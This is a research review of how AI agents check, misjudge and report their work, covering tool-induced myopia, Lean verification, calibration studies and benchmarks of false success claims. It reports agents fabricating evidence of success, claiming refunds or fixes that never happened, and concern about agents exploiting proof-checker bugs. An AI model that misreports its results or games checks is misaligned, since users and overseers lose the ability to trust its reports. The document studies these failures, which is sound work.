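The most common activity is checking, as in the attempt with the misplaced folder. Repairing the wrong problem takes up the most steps, because each repair can look reasonable even when the diagnosis is wrong. Agents fabricate evidence of success in 26% of failed attempts, including those where fabrication wasn't the main activity. In 84% of these, the fabrication begins at or after the point of no return, so it is usually a reaction to failure rather than its cause.

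Mistakes are common in successful attempts too. In 71% of them, the agent made at least one error and recovered, typically within five steps. Failed recovery efforts had a median length of 12 steps. Error signals appeared about as often in successful attempts (74%) as in failed ones (72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful attempts, compared with 37% of the failed ones.

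That last difference comes partly from how responses were counted. In failed attempts, only responses before the point of no return counted, and the first visible sign often came later, so some of these agents had nothing to respond to in time. The figures still suggest that acting on errors matters more than avoiding them altogether, but the agents' behavior differed less than 92% and 37% imply.

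Another experiment tested whether an outside model could warn of failure early enough to help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the beginning of an attempt and judged whether it had already passed the point of no return. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the attempts that had passed that point when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. It flagged at most 8.7% of failures before they became irreversible.

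Knowing the requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising the share of such cases caught from 3% to 22%. For example, a reader who doesn't know which folder the user asked for can't tell that a successful command ran in the wrong one.

### Right answers with steps missing

Early work on checking mathematics with code focused more on answers than on steps. In the 2023 method of Zhou, Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 Code Interpreter checked its own final answer, so a lucky guess could get the same "true" verdict as a sound derivation.

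In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) studied what happens to the intermediate steps of a solution when a model can run Python. They collected 1,679 competition problems for which GPT-5 judged Python useful but not sufficient, because a full solution also needs reasoning. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of these classifications, and both agreed with 76.2% of them. The researchers then compared seven models with and without a Python interpreter on 1,000 of the problems.

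The researchers were looking for a failure they call tool-induced myopia, in which the model's code is appropriate and runs without errors, but the model narrows its reasoning to what the code can compute. For example, it may offer a search when the problem needs an argument. A model that uses code for an exact calculation and still gives the necessary derivation doesn't show this failure.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. It worked through a few cases by algebra, then wrote a script that tried every pairing for each starting number up to some limit. The script found three sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6. The set starting at 6 works because 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. The model concluded that the search "strongly suggests these are the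 only solutions".

The answer is correct, but the script could not rule out a solution beyond its limit. A short argument can. Call the smallest number *n*. The two products on the left use four different numbers from the set, so their sum is at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2). The product on the right is at most (n + 4)(n + 5). A solution is therefore possible only if

$$2n^2+6n+2 \le n^2+9n+20, \quad\text{that is,}\quad (n-6)(n+3)\le 0$$

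So *n* cannot exceed 6. Only six sets remain, and a script completes the proof by trying every pairing in each of them.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used three measures of reasoning besides the accuracy of the final answer. GPT-5 split each reference solution into steps and counted those missing from the model's solution. It also compared the model's two solutions to the same problem and chose the one with fewer errors. A process reward model trained on about 800,000 annotated steps also scored the solutions. These three measures cover only problems the model answered correctly. In the table, the arrows run from the result without code to the result with it.

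| Model | Correct answers | Reference steps missing | GPT-5 prefers solution with code | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% → 28.7% | 45.7% → 49.9% | 41.4% | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% → 27.0% | 48.1% → 49.9% | 45.6% | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 45.5% → 47.6% | 50.9% | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 38.8% → 43.8% | 44.0% | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% → 25.1% | 54.2% → 56.6% | 47.3% | 65.0 → 68.5 |
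| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% → 45.7% | 40.2% → 40.9% | 45.4% | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 50.9% → 52.8% | 58.6% | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8% → 43.3% | 46.2% → 48.8% | 47.6% | 76.7 → 71.1 |

On average, code made the answers better and the reasoning somewhat worse, but the models differed widely. Most of the gain in accuracy came from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. The other five models gained only 1.3 points on average, and GPT-4.1-mini lost accuracy. GPT-5 preferred the solutions with code only for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, although both left out more reference steps and got lower step scores when they used code. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model whose step score improved.

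The increase in missing steps is the most consistent result. It appears in all seven models, though it ranges from 0.7 to 5 percentage points. Some of the increase may arise because a model with code answers more problems correctly. If the additional problems are harder, their solutions may omit more steps for that reason alone. A solution that takes a different valid route also counts as missing steps.

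The step scores are hard to compare across models. Without code, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.0 and GPT-5 only 57.5, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. The researchers cite earlier findings that such scorers do badly on long and complex solutions, and they use the scores mainly to compare each model with itself. GPT-5 was one of the seven models tested, but it was also used at nearly every other stage, to select the problems, count the missing steps and choose between solutions.

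To check the automatic measures, the researchers read ten solutions per model themselves. They chose solutions that had correct answers but looked worst on the other measures, and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. This gives the measures reasonable support, but it doesn't show how common the problem is in ordinary solutions.

In most of the models, reasoning got worse as the number of tool calls grew. GPT-5 more often judged the solution without code to be better, more reference steps were missing, and step scores fell. Harder problems probably lead to more calls, so the calls themselves may not be the cause, though comparing two solutions to the same problem partly controls for difficulty. The length and complexity of the code were not significantly associated with the number of missing steps, so code length doesn't seem to explain the decline.

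With code, the models made fewer mistakes in arithmetic and algebra but more in logic, assumptions and strategy. This trade is often good for a reader who wants only the final number, but worse for one who has to rely on the argument, because a faulty assumption is usually harder to notice than an arithmetic error.

The researchers reduced the problem in GPT-4.1, the only model on which they tried a remedy. When they told GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints, GPT-5 judged the new solutions better than the old ones 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. They then trained GPT-4.1 on pairs of solutions with the same results, one with full reasoning and one that relied on the code. GPT-5 judged the trained model's solutions better 58.2% of the time, and accuracy rose slightly, to 27.6%.

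### A claim that passes 100 million tests

The three sets of integers turned out to be the complete answer, but a search with a limit can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose an agent must decide whether 61n² + 1 is ever a perfect square when *n* is a positive whole number. Replacing 61 with 60 or 62 gives a square almost immediately, since 60 × 4² + 1 = 31² and 62 × 8² + 1 = 63². For 61, the agent writes a loop, tries every *n* up to 100 million, finds no square and reports that none exists.

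The claim that 61n² + 1 is never a perfect square for a positive integer *n* is false, even though all 100 million tests agree with it. The first exception is *n* = 226,153,980, where 61n² + 1 equals 1,766,319,049². A loop three times as long would have found it, but the agent could not have known from the 100 million passes how far to go. With 991 in place of 61, the first exception has 29 digits. A computer that had tested a billion values every second since the Big Bang would have checked less than a twentieth of the values up to that point.

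Code becomes much more useful here once some algebra tells the agent what to look for. Suppose that two whole numbers *a* and *b* satisfy a² − 61b² = −1. Then

$$(a^2+61b^2)^2-61(2ab)^2=(a^2-61b^2)^2=1$$

so *n* = 2*ab* makes 61n² + 1 a perfect square. A loop that looks for *a* and *b* finds 29,718 and 3,805 after fewer than 4,000 values of *b*, and twice their product is 226,153,980. The agent can then substitute this number back to confirm the result. One exception is enough to disprove a claim about all numbers, whereas 100 million agreeing cases leave it unproved.

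### When a proof checker judges the steps

A proof checker would not have accepted those 100 million cases as a proof, because a claim about every number requires an argument that covers every number. But the agent may still have chosen the wrong theorem to prove. Suppose an agent tries to show that a sorting function works by proving that its output is always in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies the same theorem. The agent also has to prove that the output contains the same items as the input.

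*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents choose which theorems to prove about a program. The agents received Python programs with short descriptions and tests. They had to rewrite each program in Lean, a language with its own proof checker, then state and prove theorems about what it should do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how well the agents' theorems matched reference theorems that people had reviewed, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

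| System | Files Lean accepts | Stated theorems proved | Match with reference theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 100% | 23.7% | 0.102 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 11.4% | 0.098 |
| Sonnet 4.6, one call without feedback | 31.0% | 28.2% | 0.105 |

Lean accepts a file even if the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, so an agent can get every file accepted while proving only a small part of what it states. The last two rows use the same model. With Claude Code, which could run Lean and correct its files, the share of accepted files rose from 31% to 100%. The match with the reference theorems hardly changed. Lean's feedback helped the agent write files that Lean accepts, but evidently did little to improve its choice of theorem.

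The match scores are average ratings, so they don't mean that only a tenth of the theorems were faithful. An agent may also prove something true and useful that the reference set doesn't contain. The judge was the same model that Claude Code used. When Miranda and colleagues tried a different judge, its scores correlated moderately with human ratings (0.61), but it agreed less well on the ranking (0.38). Only about 57% of the theorems in the references were fully proved.

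An older benchmark of 189 programming tasks, *VERINA*, points to the same weakness with a different measure. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code in 72.6% of cases but sound and complete specifications in only 52.3%. The proofs in *VeriBench* concern the Lean version of a program, so even a perfect set of Lean theorems would not show that the original Python program behaves the same way.

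The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, did not have to choose which theorem to prove in the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function other than the negative even integers has real part 1/2. These zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) records that people had written the hypothesis in Lean long before the proof existed. That statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and Alpöge had to prove exactly that statement.

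Alpöge released the proof on November 20 as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Nobody could read that in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on four grounds. Experts had carefully reviewed the theorem's statement. Dozens of people had compiled the files without errors and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was identical to the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers had accepted the proof.

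The second and fourth grounds concern the steps of the proof, and the first and third concern what it proves. The third, which is easy to overlook, matters because a file can define its own version of a term, so a theorem may have the right name but be about something else. To rule this out, the community wrote the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, then compared the proved theorem with that statement.

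In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) looked for other ways the proof could have gone wrong. The main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no extra assumption had been added. The copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, so its definitions had not been changed. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate set of checks and explained why the Lean statements express the hypothesis and its generalised form.

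Both mathematicians ran their checks with the help of Claude Code, from the company whose model had helped find the proof. This matters less than it would if they had asked the model to judge the proof, because Claude Code issued the commands but the checkers produced the verdicts, and anyone could repeat the runs.

The checkers are programs and can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel, the small component that checks every proof, and in other checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being asked, but wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted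 Alpöge's proof.

These checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't explain the proof. Rubinstein has been writing an account for human readers, with help from several models. By November 22 the draft was 265 pages long and still depended on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

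## How confident agents are and how often they succeed

Most work that people give to agents has no proof checker to settle whether it is right. A developer can instead ask the agent how likely each patch is to work, accept the patches with high estimates and review the rest. This works only if the estimates are accurate, or at least higher for good patches than for bad ones. On one set of real software tasks, three leading models gave estimates that were two to three and a half times their success rates and hardly differed between patches that worked and patches that failed.

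### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. On average, a task requires changes to 107 lines in about four files. Each model attempted the tasks, and a separate agent built on the same model, with no memory of the attempt, estimated the probability of success.

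Before the work, the judging agent saw the task description and could explore the project's code. During the work, it read the record of the attempt up to 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. After the work, it saw the finished patch applied to the code. At every stage it could read files but not run code, because the researchers didn't want it to see test results.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
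|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate at 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Estimate at 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Estimate at 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of 17% late in the work is the only one in the table below the actual success rate. Across all models and methods, the agents estimated at least a 70% chance of success for 62% of the attempts that failed, but less than a 30% chance for only 11% of those that succeeded.

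The Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.26 to 0.77 for estimates made before the work, after it, and after looking for bugs. An agent that always answered 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than all of them.

An overconfident agent can still be useful if it is more confident about its good patches than its bad ones. AUROC measures how well its confidence separates the two, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals where reported.

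| AUROC | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| At 25% of the steps | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| At 50% | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| At 75% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| After the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| After looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

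The intervals are wide because there were only 100 tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22 of them. Only one interval starts above 0.50, and only slightly. In most cases, the data are therefore compatible with no discrimination, but also with a modest amount.

All three models predicted success slightly better before the work than after it, even though they had less information. The differences, from 0.02 to 0.09, are not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the judge from how hard the task is. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the judge put the chance of success at 45% and identified the main risk as not knowing the exact name that the underlying Chromium engine uses for the setting. After seeing a patch whose logic looked sound, it put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

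During the work, estimates of success fell in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's attempts and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's, but they fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. Claude's even fell slightly more in successful attempts, by an average of 46 points compared with 38 in failed ones. A judge that reads three quarters of an attempt may give a lower estimate just because the work is unfinished. That would explain why Claude's estimate rose from 17% to 61% once the patch was complete.

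Some of the recorded failures were probably correct patches, since OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken. In the extreme case where 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and each model solved all 30 without getting credit for any, the success rates would be 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the models' estimates after the work. The gap between estimate and success rate would shrink to 8 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and 4 for Claude. Wrong verdicts also tend to push AUROC toward 0.5, so the models may be somewhat better at telling their successes from their failures than the table shows.

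When tests require something the task never mentions, an agent may be sure that its code does what it intended but unsure that the user wanted that. A single probability can't express both. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has agents separately report their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about the request at each step. In a simulated household where half of the tasks lacked necessary details, this helped five models ask for clarification at the right times. Their average F1 score, which combines how often their questions were justified with how many incomplete requests they caught, was 73% higher than with a single confidence figure.

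### Asking for bugs instead of correctness

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the agent to find problems in a finished patch, such as edge cases and gaps, and to estimate the probability of success only after reporting them. Average estimates fell by 12 to 15 points. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The share of failed patches that got an estimate of 70% or more dropped from 72% to 45%. Judging a patch this way cost $0.52 instead of $0.23.

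One task was to make the book catalogue Open Library return an additional identifier. The patch added one line to the list of fields that the program fetches, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The agent looking for bugs traced the data further and found that the function that builds the response would still omit the identifier. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed. But on another patch that failed, the ordinary reviewer gave 92% and the agent looking for bugs gave 85%.

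When agents are overconfident, lowering their average confidence improves calibration even if they have learned nothing about individual patches. To find out whether the agents had learned anything, the researchers compared how much confidence dropped on good patches with how much it dropped on failed ones.

| Drop in the estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
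| Patches that worked | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Patches that failed | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |

The new prompt had almost the same effect on GPT-5.2-Codex as subtracting 11 or 12 points from every estimate. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 lowered their estimates more for failed patches than for successful ones, which suggests that they found real faults, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

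Asking several models doesn't solve the problem if they are all overconfident. Counting an estimate above 50% as a prediction of success, all three models made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks before starting work, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right about 38% of those.

### Accurate estimates that don't pick out the good patches

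If earlier results are available, a researcher can correct overconfidence without asking the agent anything new. Platt scaling does this by passing each stated estimate *s* through a curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

The researcher chooses *a* and *b* to make the corrected probabilities *p* fit the known results as closely as possible. As long as *a* is positive, the correction keeps the patches in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. When the original estimates contain little information, the best *a* is close to zero, and every corrected probability is near the overall success rate.

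Kaddour and colleagues found that Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates after the work from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 from the bug-finding prompt. Platt scaling didn't change the AUROC, which stayed at 0.58.

A made-up example with similar figures shows how both can be true. An agent states 90% confidence in each of 50 patches, of which 20 are right, and 60% confidence in each of another 50, of which 15 are right. Recalibration replaces each stated confidence with the actual success rate, so 90% becomes 40% and 60% becomes 30%.

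| | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the first 50 patches, 20 of them right | 90% | 40% |
| Estimate for the other 50 patches, 15 of them right | 60% | 30% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.40 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.395 | 0.225 |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The new estimates are perfectly calibrated, but a developer who accepts only the 50 patches with the higher estimate still gets 30 wrong ones. That is a success rate of 40%, compared with 35% for patches chosen at random. The Brier score falls a lot, but it is only slightly better than the 0.2275 an agent would get by stating 35% every time.

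A calibrated estimate of 35% is more useful than an overconfident 73% because it gives the developer reason to review every patch, though it offers little help in deciding which to review first. The correction also depends on the tasks. If GPT-5.2-Codex were given easier tasks and got 70% of them right, corrected estimates near 35% would be far too low.

### Whether agents learn from their own results

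An agent that sees how its earlier attempts turned out could, in principle, correct its overconfidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this by offering models nine contracts in a row for small Python tasks. A model earned $1 for a correct program, lost $1 for a wrong one and got nothing if it declined. Its prompt included the history of all earlier contracts, with the result of each one it had accepted.

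The researchers chose equal numbers of tasks that every model could solve and tasks that none could, counted over the whole experiment. A model that accepted every contract would therefore break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

After eight contracts, all the models still predicted an average success rate above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It hadn't become any better at distinguishing the tasks it would complete from those it would fail, but its estimates were already better than chance, which is enough for being more selective to raise profit.

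The models' decisions were also more cautious than their estimates. Each contract was worth accepting, on average, if the chance of success was above 50%, but the models tended to accept only when they estimated a higher chance than that. They applied their thresholds consistently, so the stated probabilities, though too high, did reflect something that guided their choices.

In a larger test without money, Barkan and colleagues asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them. The prompt warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very serious mistake. Every model was overconfident, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the researchers found no such trend for Llama or GPT. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning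 in both experiments so that a model couldn't solve the task while making its prediction. The models might have predicted better with reasoning turned on.

### Whether running code helps

The agents that judged patches in Kaddour and colleagues' study could only read code, while an agent at work can usually run it. The self-checks that Luo and colleagues measured allow a rough comparison. In their data, about 90% of right solutions passed the agent's check, and the check exposed an error in about 61% of wrong ones. If an agent simply had high confidence after a pass and low confidence after an error, its AUROC would be the average of the two rates:

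$$\frac{0.90+0.61}{2}\approx 0.76$$

The read-only judges scored between 0.51 and 0.64 after the work was done. The models and tasks were different, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from running code. The 0.76 is also for first drafts, before the agents fixed the errors their checks exposed.

Barkan and colleagues tested agents that could run commands and Python while they worked. Ten models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two. Each agent estimated its probability of eventually succeeding after every tool call, and gave a final estimate after submitting its patch. The instructions gave accurate estimates priority over solving the task.

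All ten models were overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest, became substantially less so as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident, but in Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell during the work. This may be because the Sonnet agents were predicting the result of work they were still doing, while the Opus judge was reading another agent's unfinished attempt. The models and tasks also differed.

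The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on those they failed. Their AUROC improved at first, then fell below its starting value as their confidence in the failures caught up. For several of these models, it recovered when they were asked to reflect on the submitted patch. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, separated successes from failures significantly better after finishing the task than after their first tool call. Reasoning models did no better than the others. An agent that can run code may therefore learn something about its chances but still be overconfident at the end. The experiment had no comparison group of agents that couldn't run code, so it can't show what running code contributed.

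A pilot study in *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with and without tools. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, where the tool was a Python interpreter, and on factual questions, where it was a search engine. They tested the model without the tool, with the tool and a suitable prompt, and with the tool after reinforcement learning had trained the model to use it over several turns. They then compared the model's confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three versions.

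| Questions | Tool | Confidence when wrong: no tool → prompted → trained | Accuracy: no tool → prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 → 0.915 → 0.868 | 12.2% → 4.4% → 18.2% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 → 0.904 → 0.879 | 15.7% → 5.8% → 19.8% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 → 0.913 → 0.890 | 63.4% → 48.6% → 77.0% |
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 → 0.901 → 0.948 | 15.5% → 34.3% → 43.1% |
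| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 → 0.911 → 0.967 | 18.7% → 22.4% → 27.4% |

Confidence in wrong answers fell on all three sets of problems when agents used code, but rose on both sets of questions when they used search. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback, since a search returns noisy text that can seem to support a wrong answer, while an interpreter gives a definite result that may contradict the model's answer.

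This is plausible, but the experiment changed several things at once. The lowest figures for code come from the trained model, so they combine the effects of the tool and the training. The prompted model had no extra training, so its figures are better evidence for an effect of the tool. But it also got many more problems wrong. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, its accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points and its confidence in wrong answers by only about 5, so its overall overconfidence may not have fallen. The code problems were also all mathematical and the search questions all factual, so the subject changed along with the tool.

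The model is also very small by current standards, with three billion parameters. A confidence of 0.87 in a wrong answer is still very high. The study reports confidence only for wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether confidence stayed higher for right ones. If code lowered confidence equally for both, the model would be slightly less overconfident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with rewards for calibration, because prompting alone had not solved the problem.

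### Agents that predict their own scores

Many scientific tasks have no simple pass or fail, so an agent has to predict how good its result is. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four tasks in astronomy and genomics, each with a published specialist model that the agent could find and run. One task was to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images, and another was to predict how RNA molecules fold. In some versions, the agent was prompted to state the score it expected.

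Calibration error here is the predicted score minus the actual score, divided by the distance between the specialist's score and the score of the agent's language model alone. A positive value means the agent overestimated its result. Unlike expected calibration error, it can be negative, and errors in opposite directions cancel.

| Model | Three tasks where the specialist is stronger | Astronomy questions |
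|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.093 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.092 | 0.131 |
| Step-3.7-Flash | 0.073 | 0.285 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.016 | −0.043 |

The errors are modest compared with those on software patches. Qwen3.5-122B's figure of 0.152 on the astronomy questions means it overestimated its accuracy by about 4 or 5 percentage points. The figures for the two tasks aren't directly comparable, though, because being slightly wrong about a score is a smaller mistake than being confident in a patch that fails.

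Claude Sonnet 5, the newest of these models from a leading laboratory, slightly underestimated itself, with an average error close to zero. Large errors in both directions could still produce that average. The small average error also didn't mean better work, since Claude scored a little lower than Qwen3.5-397B on the three tasks where the specialist is stronger.

All of these agents could write and run code, but in about three quarters of their runs, Qwen3.5-122B and Step-3.7-Flash checked only whether the answer had the right format. Stronger instructions to verify the answer raised the share of runs in which the agent compared its answer with some reference from 19% to only 22%, and didn't improve the calibration error much.

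Wiedmann and colleagues then gave the two models a tool that scored the current answer against the correct one. On the three tasks, the calibration error fell from 0.093 to 0.002 for Qwen3.5-122B and from 0.073 to 0.026 for Step-3.7-Flash. The improvement is partly trivial, because an agent that has just read its score can repeat it. Real users also rarely have the correct answers. However, a full recipe for the task, which revealed no answers, also reduced the error sharply. An agent that can already run code may therefore still need something reliable to compare its result with, or clear instructions for the work.

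### Agents' preference for their own work

Graphic design or a research plan may have no score to predict, and quality is a matter of judgment. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks of this kind from its own work, which require gathering context and using tools. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes judging the results by the same standards as human work. In October 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

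*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models, including the two newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. On research tasks they tended to rely on their first attempts, and their preference for their own work gave them little reason to start again.

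An agent could state probabilities that are too high and still rank the better piece of work first. Ranking its own work above something better is a different failure, and lowering all its estimates by the same amount won't fix it.

More capable models also seem to prefer their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could increase it.

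Self-preference doesn't explain the overconfidence on software patches, however. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro judge both models' patches on 25 tasks, and both judges rated GPT's patches higher. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT had also solved more of the study's 100 tasks. The simplest explanation is that both judges recognised the stronger set of patches but overrated both sets.

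Agents can also trust their own abilities too little. In Wiedmann and colleagues' study, the published specialist for astronomy questions was an older language model that answered 67% correctly. The agents' own model answered 97% correctly without any tools, but the agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs, even when the prompt didn't mention it, and averaged 69%. The same happened on medical exam questions, where the agents' own model scored 94% and the best run with the specialist scored 49%.

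## What agents report when they stop

Agents rarely state a probability when they finish a task. They are more likely to write something like "I fixed the bug and the tests pass." If the bug is still there, the agent may have run the tests, seen them pass and made an honest mistake. It may have run three of the ten test files and not mentioned that it skipped the others. Or it may have run no tests and invented the result. The user reads the same sentence in all three cases, but better tests would help only in the first.

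The evaluator's verdict shows that the work is wrong, but a researcher has to compare the report with the trajectory to find out which of these happened.

### Claims of success after a failure

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false success in 9,876 public runs of τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark. A program searched the agent's closing message in each failed run for phrases the agent uses to claim completion, such as "successfully" or "all set", and phrases it uses to admit failure or hand the customer to a person. A failed run counted as a false success if the message contained only the first type, and as ambiguous if it contained both or neither. Human readers agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200 runs not labeled ambiguous.

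| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes as a share of failed runs | False successes as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

The 616 false successes are more than a third of the failures but only about 6% of all runs. Counting every ambiguous failure as a false success would raise the 6% to 10%. A customer told that everything is done would want to know how often such messages are false, which is about 7% of the time if all 8,146 successful runs ended with a claim of success.

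False success is rare in the telecom tasks, possibly because the simulated customer can check whether the fix worked. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because telecom is the only domain where the customer can do this, and it had only 15 false successes. Telecom agents also failed half as often as the others, and in 79% of their failures they admitted the problem or transferred the customer.

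The share of failures that ended in a false success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The two Claude models were at 30–35%, and the Gemini models at roughly 40–50%. Qwen reasons at length before it answers, but in these runs it tended to reason that the action must have worked rather than check the database.

These figures are evidence of error, but they don't show whether the agents were honest. In one of Advani's examples, an agent tells an airline customer that a $686 refund has gone through, when the database has no record of it. An agent could also pay a refund that company policy forbids and truthfully report that it paid. The labelling rule would count this as a false success too, because the run failed and the agent reported completion.

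A second set of runs comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks. Agents there record "success" or "fail" in a database, so classifying their reports doesn't depend on wording. Advani used two agent designs that sometimes record a failure, running on older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Of their 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success". Those 1,425 are 17% of the full collection of 8,190 runs. The true share of all runs that failed but recorded "success" is probably higher, because the two designs that Advani excluded record "success" whenever they finish.

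### Whether easy tasks have more false successes

Advani also concludes that easier tasks have higher rates of false success. In AppWorld, agents reported success in 88.2% of failed runs at the lowest of three difficulty levels, 76.0% at the middle one and 70.1% at the highest. But agents usually fail fewer easy tasks, so a higher share of failed runs doesn't necessarily mean that false success is more common across all runs.

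Suppose agents fail 20% of the easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones. False successes would then make up about 18% of easy runs (0.20 × 88.2%) and 42% of hard runs (0.60 × 70.1%), so they would be more common on hard tasks even though a larger share of the failures on easy tasks are false successes. Easy tasks would produce more false successes per run only if agents failed them at least 80% as often as they failed hard ones.

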